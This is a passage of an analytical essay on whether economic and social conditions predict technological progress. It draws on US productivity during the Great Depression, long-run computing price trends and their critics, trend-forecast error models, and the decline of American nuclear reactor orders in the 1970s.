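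Engeser and colleagues found a more favourable result for school performance. They scored the bestselling children's books of 1996 in seven regions of Germany. Where the books emphasised achievement more, 15-year-olds had better test results. The link was weak in 2000 but strong in 2006, when the pupils tested were old enough to have been small children in 1996. However, seven regions is a very small sample, and the researchers had formed some of them by grouping states with similar test results. The regional differences in the books were also fairly stable between 1996 and 2006, so it is hard to tell whether the earlier books predicted later test results or simply reflected a lasting difference between regions.

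### American schoolbooks and patents

Unlike these studies, one by the psychologists deCharms and Moeller (1962) measured invention. It compared achievement themes in American school readers with the number of patents per million people from 1800 to 1950. The psychologists took four typical readers from each 20-year period and scored every third page. The achievement scores rose from 1800 to a peak around 1890 and then fell steadily, and the patent rate followed nearly the same course.

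This is the most direct test of the link between culture and invention in this line of research, but it has only eight data points, one for each 20-year period. Two series that each rise once and fall once will match closely even if they are unconnected. The number of patents also depends on patent law and on how often inventors apply.

The study provides little help with forecasting because the school readers changed at almost the same time as the patents. McClelland thought the readers changed slightly earlier, but conceded that the difference was too small to support a causal claim. The data points are also 20 years apart, which is too far to detect a lead of five or ten years. He argued that patents themselves come a decade or more before wider economic growth, so readers and patents might both help predict it. A forecaster who believed this in 1930, as the Great Depression was beginning,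 would have expected technical progress to slow because achievement themes in American schoolbooks had been declining for forty years.

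## Technical progress in the United States during the Great Depression

If technical progress depends on the economic climate, it should have been slow in the United States during the 1930s. Between 1929 and the bottom of the slump, annual national income fell from about $80 billion to $40 billion, partly because prices fell. Thousands of banks closed, and in 1940 more than 14 percent of workers were still unemployed.

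Yet Field (2003) argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that American technology advanced faster from 1929 to 1941 than in any comparable period. The country produced 33 to 40 percent more in 1941 than in 1929, with about the same hours of labour and amount of private capital. The range comes from different ways of comparing output over time, according to Econlib's review of Field's 2011 book on the subject.

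### Comparing peak years

Field measures progress by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

Capital here means buildings and equipment. The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, about 23 and 77 percent in this period. If neither input grew, the last two terms are zero and all output growth counts as TFP growth. Growth of 33 percent over twelve years is 2.4 percent a year, and growth of 40 percent is 2.8 percent a year.

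Field's 2003 estimate of TFP growth was 2.31 percent a year for the private economy outside farming, compared with 2.02 percent for 1919 to 1929. He used data from the economist John Kendrick, who had instead found that TFP growth in the private economy fell from 2 percent a year in the 1920s to 1.6 percent between 1929 and 1937.

Kendrick and Field disagree because they chose different end years. Suppose a factory with 100 machines makes 1,000 radios in a good year and 600 in a slump. Output per machine falls by 40 percent, although the technology has not changed. When demand recovers, output per machine rises again, even without new technology. Comparing a boom year with a slump year therefore mixes the effects of technical change and idle machinery. Field avoids this by comparing peak years. Unemployment was 3.2 percent in 1929 but 14.3 percent in 1937, so Kendrick had compared a boom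 with an incomplete recovery. By 1941 unemployment had fallen to 9.9 percent.

Although the United States was already rearming in 1941, factories had hardly had time to learn from war production, so rearmament is a weak objection to using that year. Military spending was only about 5 percent of national output in 1941, and 97.5 percent of the military spending of 1941 to 1945 was still to come. TFP also did not grow faster after factories had gained that experience. Field puts its growth at 1.29 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, well below the rate in the 1930s.

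### Laboratories, roads and railways

Industrial research grew throughout the Depression. American manufacturers employed 10,918 research scientists and engineers in 1933, about 73 percent more than in 1929, and 27,777 by 1940. Employment in other occupations collapsed between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturers' research spending more than doubled in real terms over the decade. Chemical companies were especially productive, and DuPont's new materials included nylon and Teflon.

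The Depression is a poor test of whether research needs money, because funding for industrial research rose even while the economy was collapsing.

Governments built roads, bridges and airports. The value of streets and highways rose from 6.5 percent of the value of private capital in 1929 to 10.7 percent in 1941, and trucks carried a growing share of freight. The road building was only partly a response to the slump, since the stock of roads had been growing even faster in the late 1920s.

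A shortage of money seems to have helped the railways become more productive. Their capital shrank after 1931, and managers looked for ways to get more out of what they had. Railway total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, up from 1.6 percent in the 1920s. Econlib describes other improvements that were small and practical, including a treatment that made wooden railway ties last twenty years instead of eight, and car paint that dried in hours instead of three weeks.

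Field thinks the decade's technical progress was partly luck, and that advances in chemicals, aviation and electrical machinery were largely independent of the Depression. He doesn't claim that the Depression caused most of the progress.

Field (2026) restates the case in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* and names research, public infrastructure and the completion of factories' move to electric power as the three main causes. He now estimates TFP growth at almost 3 percent a year, up from 2.31 percent. Most of the increase comes from two revisions he had made by 2013: he switched to newer output statistics and corrected for the workers and machines still idle in 1941.

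### A lower estimate

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, recalculated American TFP and concluded that it did not grow fastest in the 1930s. Their data on 38 industries cover 78 percent of the private economy, compared with 54 percent in Kendrick's work. They also measured capital by the services it provides, so a machine that wears out quickly counts for more per dollar than a building.

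The most important change Bakker and colleagues made to Kendrick's estimates was to account for education. High school enrolment among Americans aged 14 to 17 rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. Kendrick allowed for people moving into better-paid occupations, but he treated a clerk in 1941 as equivalent to a clerk in 1929, even if the later clerk had four more years of schooling. Bakker and colleagues grouped workers by industry, sex, age and education, and weighted each group by its wages in the 1940 census. On this measure, the quality of labour rose by about 0.6 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, three times Kendrick's figure.

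Output per hour grew by 2.48 percent a year over the period. By Kendrick's figures, extra capital accounts for 0.04 percentage points of this and better labour for 0.16, which leaves 2.27 for total factor productivity (TFP) after rounding. Bakker and colleagues attribute 0.15 points to capital and 0.46 to labour, which leaves 1.86 for TFP.

| Period | TFP growth from Kendrick's data, percent a year | TFP growth in Bakker and colleagues, percent a year |
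|---|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 1.97 | 1.63 |
| 1929–1941 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| 1941–1948 | 1.51 | not given |
| 1948–1960 | not given | 1.98 |
| 1960–1973 | not given | 2.21 |
| 1973–1989 | not given | 0.48 |

The post-war figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which subtracts the effect of improvements in education, so comparing them with Kendrick's higher figure for the 1930s unfairly favors the 1930s.

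Field's correction for idle resources would restore the ranking. He estimated that TFP would have been 5.6 percent higher in 1941 at full employment. Bakker and colleagues reply that the usual unemployment figure includes people in government relief jobs, and that the rate was about 6 percent if those people are not counted as unemployed. Manufacturing wages also rose by 10.6 percent in 1941, which suggests that employers were already short of workers. Bakker and colleagues have the stronger argument, although Field's 2026 article doesn't discuss it. In the 2019 version of their paper, they state their conclusion more mildly, calling the record unlikely.

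The dispute over which period had the fastest growth also concerns a small difference. At Bakker and colleagues' rates, TFP rose by 25 percent in the twelve years to 1941 and by 27 percent in the twelve years after 1948. Their estimates still show faster growth in the Depression than in the 1920s, and far faster than in the 1970s and 1980s.

Extending the 1920s rate of TFP growth from 1929 would have given a forecast of 22 percent growth by 1941, slightly below the actual 25 percent. Lowering that forecast in anticipation of the slump would have made it less accurate. But nobody could have made this exact forecast in 1929, because economists had no such TFP figures until decades later.

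The trend forecast also works only for the economy as a whole. Manufacturing TFP grew by 4.7 percent a year in the 1920s but by 2.3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Extending the 1920s trend would have predicted total growth of about 76 percent over the later period, but the actual figure was 32 percent. Faster growth in farming and in wholesale and retail trade made up the difference. The slump may have slowed TFP growth in manufacturing, but the 1920s were also exceptional, since manufacturing TFP had hardly grown in the previous twenty years.

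### Invention, adoption and measured productivity

A slump can affect invention, the adoption of inventions and measured productivity in different ways. Nylon and television, both inventions of the period, had barely begun to affect output by 1941. Field describes such advances as stocking a larder from which the economy drew in the 1950s and 1960s. TFP growth in the 1930s therefore understates how much people were inventing, and some of that growth came from wider use of older inventions.

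Adoption slowed where it required new equipment. The total power of electric motors driving factory machinery grew by 6.2 percent a year in the 1920s and 2.9 percent a year in the 1930s. Bakker and colleagues found that industries that added more motors had larger productivity gains in the 1920s, but found no clear link in the 1930s. This weakens the case for the first of Field's causes, and he accepts that most of the move to electric power took place in the 1920s. Reorganising a railway or a shop needs less investment, which may be why such changes continued.

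Measured productivity can also rise without new technology when weak firms close, because their exit raises the average. Field agrees that this happened among carmakers, but argues that much of the effect would have reversed as employment recovered before the war.

The evidence on invention itself is mixed. Field cites three historical lists of major innovations that peak in the 1930s, and some economists have taken such lists as evidence that depressions trigger innovation. But the total number of patents fell sharply.

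### Bank failures and inventors

Studies of the banking crisis help explain how patents could fall while important innovations continued. *Crisis Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2020) compared counties where banks suspended business with other counties in the same state. It looked separately at patents from firms and from independent inventors, who were the largest source of patents before the 1930s.

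Independent patenting fell by 13 percentage points more in counties where banks closed than in counties where they stayed open. This difference is the estimated effect of the crisis, and it appeared in every major field of technology. The two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the crisis, which makes it more likely that the banking trouble caused the difference. The gap lasted for about seventy years.

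Damage to finance explains the change in patenting better than weak demand does, since changes in local retail sales did not predict changes in patenting. Independent inventors borrowed little from banks, but they relied on funding from wealthy local people, who lost money in the same crisis.

Patenting by firms showed no such fall. Independent inventors in the affected counties became more likely to patent within a firm, and those counties' patents as a whole received as many later citations as before, so the lost patents were probably minor. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that the decline was larger for young and inexperienced inventors and for lower-quality patents. Innovation by large firms increased.

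Some large firms also suffered. Babina and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas, which found that firms with research laboratories before the Depression produced fewer and worse patents where banks were in trouble. The two results are compatible because a county's total can hold steady if some firms gain while others lose.

Comparisons between places also can't show how much invention the whole country lost. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, found that surviving banks cut their lending when frightened customers withdrew money. These cuts explain about a third of the fall in bank lending from 1929 to 1932, more than twice as much as bank failures do. Inventors in the apparently unaffected counties probably suffered too, so 13 percent probably understates the damage.

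The state of local finance would therefore have helped a forecaster assess independent inventors, but it would have misled them about American technology as a whole, because research was moving into large companies that could pay for it themselves.

### Hansen's argument for lasting stagnation

Some economists at the time thought the slump might never fully end. The Harvard economist Alvin Hansen warned of "secular stagnation", a lasting condition of weak recoveries and high unemployment, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association on 28 December 1938. The address was published as Hansen (1939), *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*.

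Hansen reasoned that an economy reaches full employment only if investment fills the gap between what people spend and what they would earn if everyone had work. In the 19th century, growing populations, new territory and new technology had given businesses reasons to invest. He guessed that population growth and new territory together accounted for about half of the century's investment, and both were dwindling. The American population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s and was growing half as fast in the 1930s. Technology would therefore have to advance faster than before to keep everyone employed.

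Hansen saw no basis for assuming that new industries were "a thing of the past", but also none for counting on the rapid arrival of another industry as large as the railways or the car. He thought such industries arrived at irregular and sometimes long intervals. He was more definite about his own time, writing that "nothing has emerged in the decade in which we are now living." He blamed the weak recovery partly on a lack of innovations big enough to absorb large investments. He also thought that monopolies were slowing progress by keeping old machines in use and shelving patents.

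Bakker and colleagues say that TFP growth of nearly 1.9 percent a year makes Hansen's fears implausible, but this misses part of his argument. Hansen was worried about investment, and private capital hardly grew between 1929 and 1941. TFP can rise quickly while firms invest little, and Hansen himself had warned that capital-saving inventions could add to the problem.

Hansen's forecast failed after the war, when investment recovered. In *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth*, Storm attributes the recovery to a growing middle class, the spread of suburbs, and Cold War military spending, which also paid for much more research. Several of the products that people would buy, including television, were already close to market when Hansen spoke. He had also relied on population forecasts that implied growth of about 5 million in the 1940s, but the population grew by about 19 million.

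An early critic, George Terborgh, questioned whether the economy needed another giant industry. In a passage from his 1945 book, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *George Terborgh’s The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (2014), he argues that ten small new industries can stimulate as much investment as one great one, and that only the total matters. The productivity record of the 1930s fits his view better than Hansen's, since the gains came from many industries at once.

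Economists' pessimism outlasted the conditions that produced it. Backhouse and Boianovsky, in *Secular stagnation*, found that academic journals used that phrase more and more often until 1950, by which time the post-war boom had begun.

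## The falling cost of computing through slumps and wars

American productivity stayed close to its earlier trend through the Depression, and some technologists think computing is even less sensitive to what happens in society. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the best-known version of this view in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He describes recessions, including the Great Depression, as "a fairly weak cycle on top of the underlying exponential growth", and writes that the economy later returns to where it would have been without them.

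The investor Steve Jurvetson makes the same claim about computing that Kurzweil made about the economy in Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), a talk Jurvetson gave during a recession. Companies come and go, he says, but the Depression and both world wars had no meaningful effect on the path of innovation. He calls its pace "exogenous to the economy", meaning that economic conditions don't influence it. If he is right, AI forecasters can ignore the economic climate, at least when forecasting hardware.

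### Kurzweil's curve

Jurvetson's evidence is a chart by Kurzweil of how many calculations per second $1,000 has bought since about 1900. It covers five kinds of machine: electromechanical calculators, then computers built from relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits (chips). Each point is a machine that offered the best value of its day. According to Kurzweil, computing power doubled every three years early in the 20th century, every two years in the middle and every year by the early 2000s. He fits the data with a formula:

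log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This gives −5 for 1900, or about one calculation every 28 hours. It gives 16 for 2023, which is Kurzweil's estimate of the capacity of a human brain.

The formula has been fairly accurate since he published it. For 2016 it predicts about 65 trillion calculations per second per $1,000. That year the chip company Nvidia sold a graphics card that performed about 11 trillion for $1,200, or 9 trillion per $1,000. This is a seventh of the forecast, but the formula predicts that level for 2013, so progress was only about three years behind.

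Kurzweil's own explanation of the curve makes progress depend on money, however. He assumes that computing power is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that

growth of *W* per year = *c* × *N* × *W*

where *N* is the resources that people devote to computing and *c* is a constant. Growth speeds up in this model because *N* itself grows exponentially. If a slump halved *N* for ten years, computing would improve at half the usual percentage rate for those ten years, and nothing in the equation would make up the loss afterwards. Kurzweil's theory therefore implies that slumps are harmless only if spending on computing holds up.

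### A break around the Second World War

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for a much larger set of 253 devices. He measured them against a person calculating by hand, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, he linked several tests together. As a check, a colleague timed a Dell computer on plain addition and multiplication. By that test, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion on the linked scale.

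The table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages.

| Period | Fall in the price of computing, percent a year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46 | 1.1 years |

The cost of computing showed hardly any trend before the war that the Depression could have interrupted. Nordhaus's estimate of 0.6 percent a year is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in a contest in Tokyo, averaging 75 seconds on the addition tasks to the operator's 120. Forecasters can therefore learn very little from the claim that progress in computing continued uninterrupted through the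 1930s.

Kurzweil's formula implies a gain of about 6,000 times between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus estimates a gain of perhaps ten times from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Some of the gap arises because Nordhaus includes operating costs and Kurzweil plots only the best machines. Nordhaus also warns that his early data are crude, with estimates for some machines differing by a factor of three, but errors of that size can't explain the gap. Kurzweil's smooth formula is fitted to the whole century, so it spreads the sudden improvement of the 1940s over the decades before it.

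Nordhaus's best estimate for the break is 1944, although neighbouring years fit the data almost as well. Relays, vacuum tubes and the idea of storing a program in memory all came into computing around the war, and early uses included calculating the paths of shells and designing atomic weapons. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Jurvetson's claim that the world wars made no difference, though it doesn't prove that the war caused the acceleration, because electronic computers might have arrived soon anyway.

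A forecaster who extended the pre-war trend in 1945 would have expected computing to become about 6 percent cheaper by 1955, but it became about 90 times cheaper. The public mood would not have improved the forecast, since nothing in it suggested that electronic computers were coming. Military research budgets might have helped, but much of the work was secret.

Jurvetson's case is much stronger after 1945. The price of computing fell quickly in every period, through several recessions, and even the slowest decade brought a ninefold improvement. That decade, 1975 to 1985, overlaps with a long period of slow American productivity growth, but the evidence that the economic climate slowed computing is weak. The slowdown in computing is not quite statistically significant, and Nordhaus leaves its cause open. Progress in computing sped up sharply after 1985, while productivity in the wider economy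 was still growing slowly. Nordhaus's decade averages would also hide a dip that lasted only a year or two.

Nordhaus adds that this growth took place in "the world's most stable country". The post-war record therefore covers ordinary recessions and distant wars, but not the collapse of the society doing most of the research.

### Disputes over the choice of points

In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asks whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. Lanier writes that someone could choose Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He accepts that exponential trends exist but thinks they are local and end when they meet a limit, as the growth in dinosaurs' size did.

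Kurzweil answers in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines only makes the trend clearer, and he asks whether Lanier can name a device from 1901 that offers better value than one from 2001. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve, improving quickly and then levelling off. As a technology nears its limit, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement, as they did when vacuum tubes could not be made any smaller and transistors took over.

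This reply shows that computing improved enormously, which Lanier had not denied. Whether it improved at a steady rate is a separate question. Nordhaus's larger sample partly supports each man on this, because it shows rapid growth since 1945 but little before. The argument about replacements is better. It explains how computing can keep improving when each type of machine runs into limits, but not why the next type should arrive on time.

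The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi goes further in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* and argues that Moore's Law never held. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Others turned this into a law that computing power doubles, or its price halves, every 18 months, which Moore never said. Tuomi found that the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, then every 33 months, and then every 54 months for much of the 1990s. By one estimate he cites, the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers halved only every 50 months from 1976 to 1989.

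These figures show slower price declines than Nordhaus's partly because a desktop computer includes a case, a hard drive and software, whose prices fall more slowly than the price of calculation, which Nordhaus measured. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a processor that cost $218.

Kurzweil dismissed Tuomi's criticism by comparing two computers he had used. The one he used at MIT in 1967 cost several million dollars, and the other cost $2,000 and was 4,000 times as fast. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post written with Luke Muehlhauser, Rieber points out that the two men defined "exponential" differently. Tuomi meant growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used the word very loosely. A forecaster needs to know how constant the rate is. Someone who extended the 1975 to 1985 trend for another ten years would have expected computing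 to become about 9 times cheaper, but it became about 1,700 times cheaper.

Some computing trends have also slowed or stopped. Rieber reports that processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004 because of physical limits, although chips kept gaining transistors. Hard-drive prices fell for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories. Prices rose and then stayed fairly flat. The economist Kenneth Flamm found that the performance of general-purpose processors improved far more slowly after 2000 than in the late 1990s. Recent versions of Kurzweil's chart have stayed near the trend by switching to Nvidia's graphics chips. Kurzweil could fairly call this another replacement, and Lanier could fairly call it choosing the points, because these chips are much faster at the calculations AI needs but can't substitute for a general-purpose processor.

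Tuomi also disputes the idea that chips improved independently of the economy. In his account, new markets repeatedly rescued the industry from trouble, first calculators and digital watches, then larger computers, then the IBM PC in the mid-1980s and the internet in the mid-1990s. During the slump of 1984 and 1985, Intel gave up making memory chips because staying would have required $400 million for new factories. The price of memory fell by 37 percent a year from 1980 to 1985 but by only 19 percent a year from 1986 to 1991. Prices reflect gluts and shortages as well as technology, so the slower decline doesn't prove that invention slowed, but it does show that market conditions could make a forecast of memory prices wrong.

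Tuomi expected this self-sustaining growth to end soon, because computing had become too large a part of the economy to keep growing faster than demand. He was too pessimistic about computing as a whole. About a decade later, Rieber and Muehlhauser found that calculations per dollar were still growing exponentially.

### The error in a trend forecast

A climate indicator has to improve on the best simple trend forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, each year's shock to the log cost is permanent, so later forecasts start from the new cost, not from the old trend line. Kurzweil instead describes an economy that rebounds to its old trend after a depression.

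The expected size of the error is

expected squared error = *K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

where τ is the number of years ahead, *m* is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used, and *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The term τ appears because shocks accumulate. The term τ²/*m* appears because the forecaster has only estimated the average rate, and a mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast.

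Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of data on the price of a transistor, which gives 37 yearly changes. The log price fell by an average of 0.50 a year, a price drop of about 39 percent, and *K* was 0.24.

1. The log price should fall by 10 × 0.50 = 5, which brings the price to 1/148 of its starting level.
2. The term in the last brackets is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7.
3. The expected squared error is 0.24² × 36/34 × 12.7 = 0.77, so the typical error in the log price is 0.88.
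4. An error of 0.88 in the log is a factor of 2.4 in the price, giving a range from about 1/60 to 1/360.

Even this range is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead, and the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. With their correction for this, the typical error for the transistor rises to 1.18, or a factor of 3.3.

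Dividing the forecast error by the yearly rate of improvement converts it into years. An error of 1.18 at 0.50 a year means the transistor reaches a given price about 2.4 years early or late. The same calculation for solar modules, which improved by only about 10 percent a year, gives 7.5 years. A perfect climate indicator could therefore improve a ten-year transistor forecast by only a couple of years, but it could help much more with a technology that improves more slowly.

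The model's success depends partly on which technologies Farmer and Lafond included. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically reliable improvement, among them nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They based this choice on each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the start would not have had. Their results show how accurate trend forecasts are for technologies that keep improving, but not how often a promising technology stops improving.

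### Progress with time or with production

Forecasters use the name "Moore's law" for any rule in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The main alternative is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It makes cost depend on experience instead of the calendar:

cost = *a* × (total units produced so far)^(−*b*)

Under Wright's law, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. Suppose the cut is 20 percent and total production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by about 11 percent a year, as it would under a Moore's law with that rate. Now suppose a slump reduces sales, so that the next doubling takes four years. Moore's law still predicts a fall of about 11 percent a year, but Wright's law predicts only about 5 percent. The economic climate matters under Wright's law because it affects how much people buy.

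It is usually hard to tell which law is right, because production of a successful technology tends to grow exponentially, and both laws then give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' errors on past data. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Cause and effect are also unclear, since falling prices lead people to buy more.

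*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) addresses both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered aircraft and ships to fight the war, not because prices had fallen, so reverse causation is much less of a concern. Output also rose and fell too abruptly to follow a steady trend over time, so the study could separate the effects of time and experience, which were roughly similar in size.

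If that split applied to another product whose cost falls by 10 percent a year, a slump that halved the growth of total production would slow the fall to about 7.5 percent a year. Ordinary yearly shocks could hide a change that small. Applying the figure directly to chips would be risky, though, because wartime factories made very different products under unusual pressure.

The half that came with time may also depend on society. It covers everything other than production experience that improved over the years, and that could include government-funded research. The study therefore sets no upper limit on how much climate matters, but it does show that a war can lower costs by creating demand, even when people have good reason to be gloomy.

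### Rising research effort

The price of computing could have kept falling because nothing affected it, or because people worked harder and harder to keep it falling. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, support the second explanation. They divide the pace of progress into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to the 2010s. Over the same period, the research effort behind that growth rose to more than 18 times its original level. Research effort is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so it approximates the number of researchers. If the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to it at the end of the period as at the start.

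If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, progress would almost certainly have slowed, though not necessarily to an eighteenth of its usual rate, or about 2 percent a year. With fewer researchers, the industry would have reached the hardest problems later, so the slowdown would have been more gradual.

According to Tuomi, Moore reported in 1979 that the working hours needed to design chips were growing exponentially, and that design costs would double about every two years once wages were included. The cost of a new chip factory also rose roughly exponentially, reaching $2 billion in 2002.

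Chip research kept growing through the recessions, much as American industrial research had in the 1930s, so the smooth cost curve shows what happens when a slump leaves research funding largely intact. It can't show that progress would survive a long fall in funding, because the industry has not been through one. National mood might still be irrelevant, since chip companies invested for profit through gloomy and hopeful years. Research spending is a more promising indicator, although a forecaster who expected it to keep growing would have made much the same forecast as one who extended the cost trend.

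Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates that the performance of AI chips has grown by 43 percent a year, doubling every 1.9 years. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 30 percent a year. That decline is close to Nordhaus's rate for 1965 to 1975 and well below his rates for the two decades after 1985. AI developers have increased their computing power much faster by spending more each year. With a fixed budget, the computing power they could buy would double only about every two years.

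## Nuclear power and public opposition since the 1970s

Unlike chip makers, the American nuclear industry has gone through a long fall in investment. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, then none for decades. Many people take this as proof that public fear can stop a technology.

The popular account dates the turn against nuclear power to March 1979. *The China Syndrome*, a film about managers who cover up a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, opened on 16 March. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but 65,000 people attended an anti-nuclear rally in Washington that May, and 200,000 protested in New York in September. Regulators authorised no new reactor construction between 1979 and 2012. Trevor Klee, who uses this history to argue that a similar backlash will delay AGI, calls the accident a decisive turning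 point. In *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak* (1983), Cohen and Lichter argued that activists, worried citizens and especially the mass media had taken control of decisions about nuclear power from experts.

### Orders and cancellations

The record of nuclear plant orders doesn't fit this account. The figures below come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report by the US Energy Information Administration.

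| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

US reactor orders collapsed in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. If utilities had kept ordering about 40 reactors a year, as they did in 1973, they would have ordered another 200 by the end of 1978. They ordered 41 and later cancelled all of them, according to Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011). By the time *The China Syndrome* opened in March 1979, American utilities had gone more than five years without ordering a reactor that they later finished.

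Of the 100 reactor cancellations up to 1982, 52 came before 1979. Koomey and Hultman put the share at about 40 percent, probably because they include cancellations after 1982. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island therefore can't explain why orders fell, though it may have caused some later cancellations and kept orders from recovering.

### Demand, interest rates and regulation

The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for each cancellation, mostly from the utilities. The reasons included lower forecasts of electricity demand for 52 of the 100 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, and changing or uncertain regulation for 38. For 18, another source of power had become cheaper. Most cancellations had more than one reason, and regulation was never the only one. Utilities had an obvious motive to blame regulators instead of their own planning, yet they cited demand more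 often.

Demand mattered so much because a reactor could take a decade or more to license and build. Until the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year. At that rate, a utility with a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts could expect to need about 970 megawatts of new capacity within ten years. At 3 percent growth, it would need only about 340.

Growth did fall to about 3 percent after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised energy prices. By September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had put off building 70 reactors they had already ordered. They normally aimed for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more.

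Many utilities expected rapid growth to return. In the East Central region, their forecasts of annual growth in peak demand fell from 8.1 percent in 1972 to 6.6 percent in 1975, 4.4 percent in 1978 and 3.0 percent in 1981. Even companies whose investments depended on forecasting demand took most of a decade to accept that its growth had slowed.

Higher interest rates made long projects much more expensive. New bonds from utilities with good credit paid 4.7 percent in 1965 and 13.4 percent in 1980. Suppose a reactor costs $1 billion before interest, and the utility borrows the money in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. Interest adds about $100 million if construction takes five years at the 1965 rate, and about $880 million if it takes ten years at the 1980 rate. A rule that delayed construction therefore added far more to a reactor's cost in 1980 than it would have in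 1965.

In this case the economic climate would have helped a forecaster. Public data on electricity use and borrowing costs showed warning signs in 1974, a year before reactor orders collapsed. But a forecaster in 1972 would have needed to foresee the oil embargo.

Direct opposition appears in the record of only seven of the 100 cancellations. Residents fought one plant because they feared it would warm Cayuga Lake in New York, and environmentalists objected to two reactors that would have drawn cooling water from the Hudson River. In 1976 California banned new nuclear sites until the radioactive waste problem was closer to a solution, which contributed to the cancellation of four reactors. State authorities refused to certify six others, for mixed reasons.

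Opposition may have done more damage indirectly, by encouraging stricter regulation. But many new rules dealt with safety problems that engineers had discovered at working reactors, so not all regulation resulted from public fear.

### Construction costs in different countries

Defenders of the popular account put more weight on costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that Three Mile Island made reactors already under construction far more expensive, and that the United States stopped building them as a result.

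According to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American plants completed in the 1960s took three to five years to build, while by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 12 to 17 years. Construction costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and then required plants to have approved evacuation plans.

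But the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that costs had already risen by 190 percent across the 48 reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and Hultman add that some utilities slowed construction because they no longer needed the power. New rules also didn't ruin every project. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction in 1979, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

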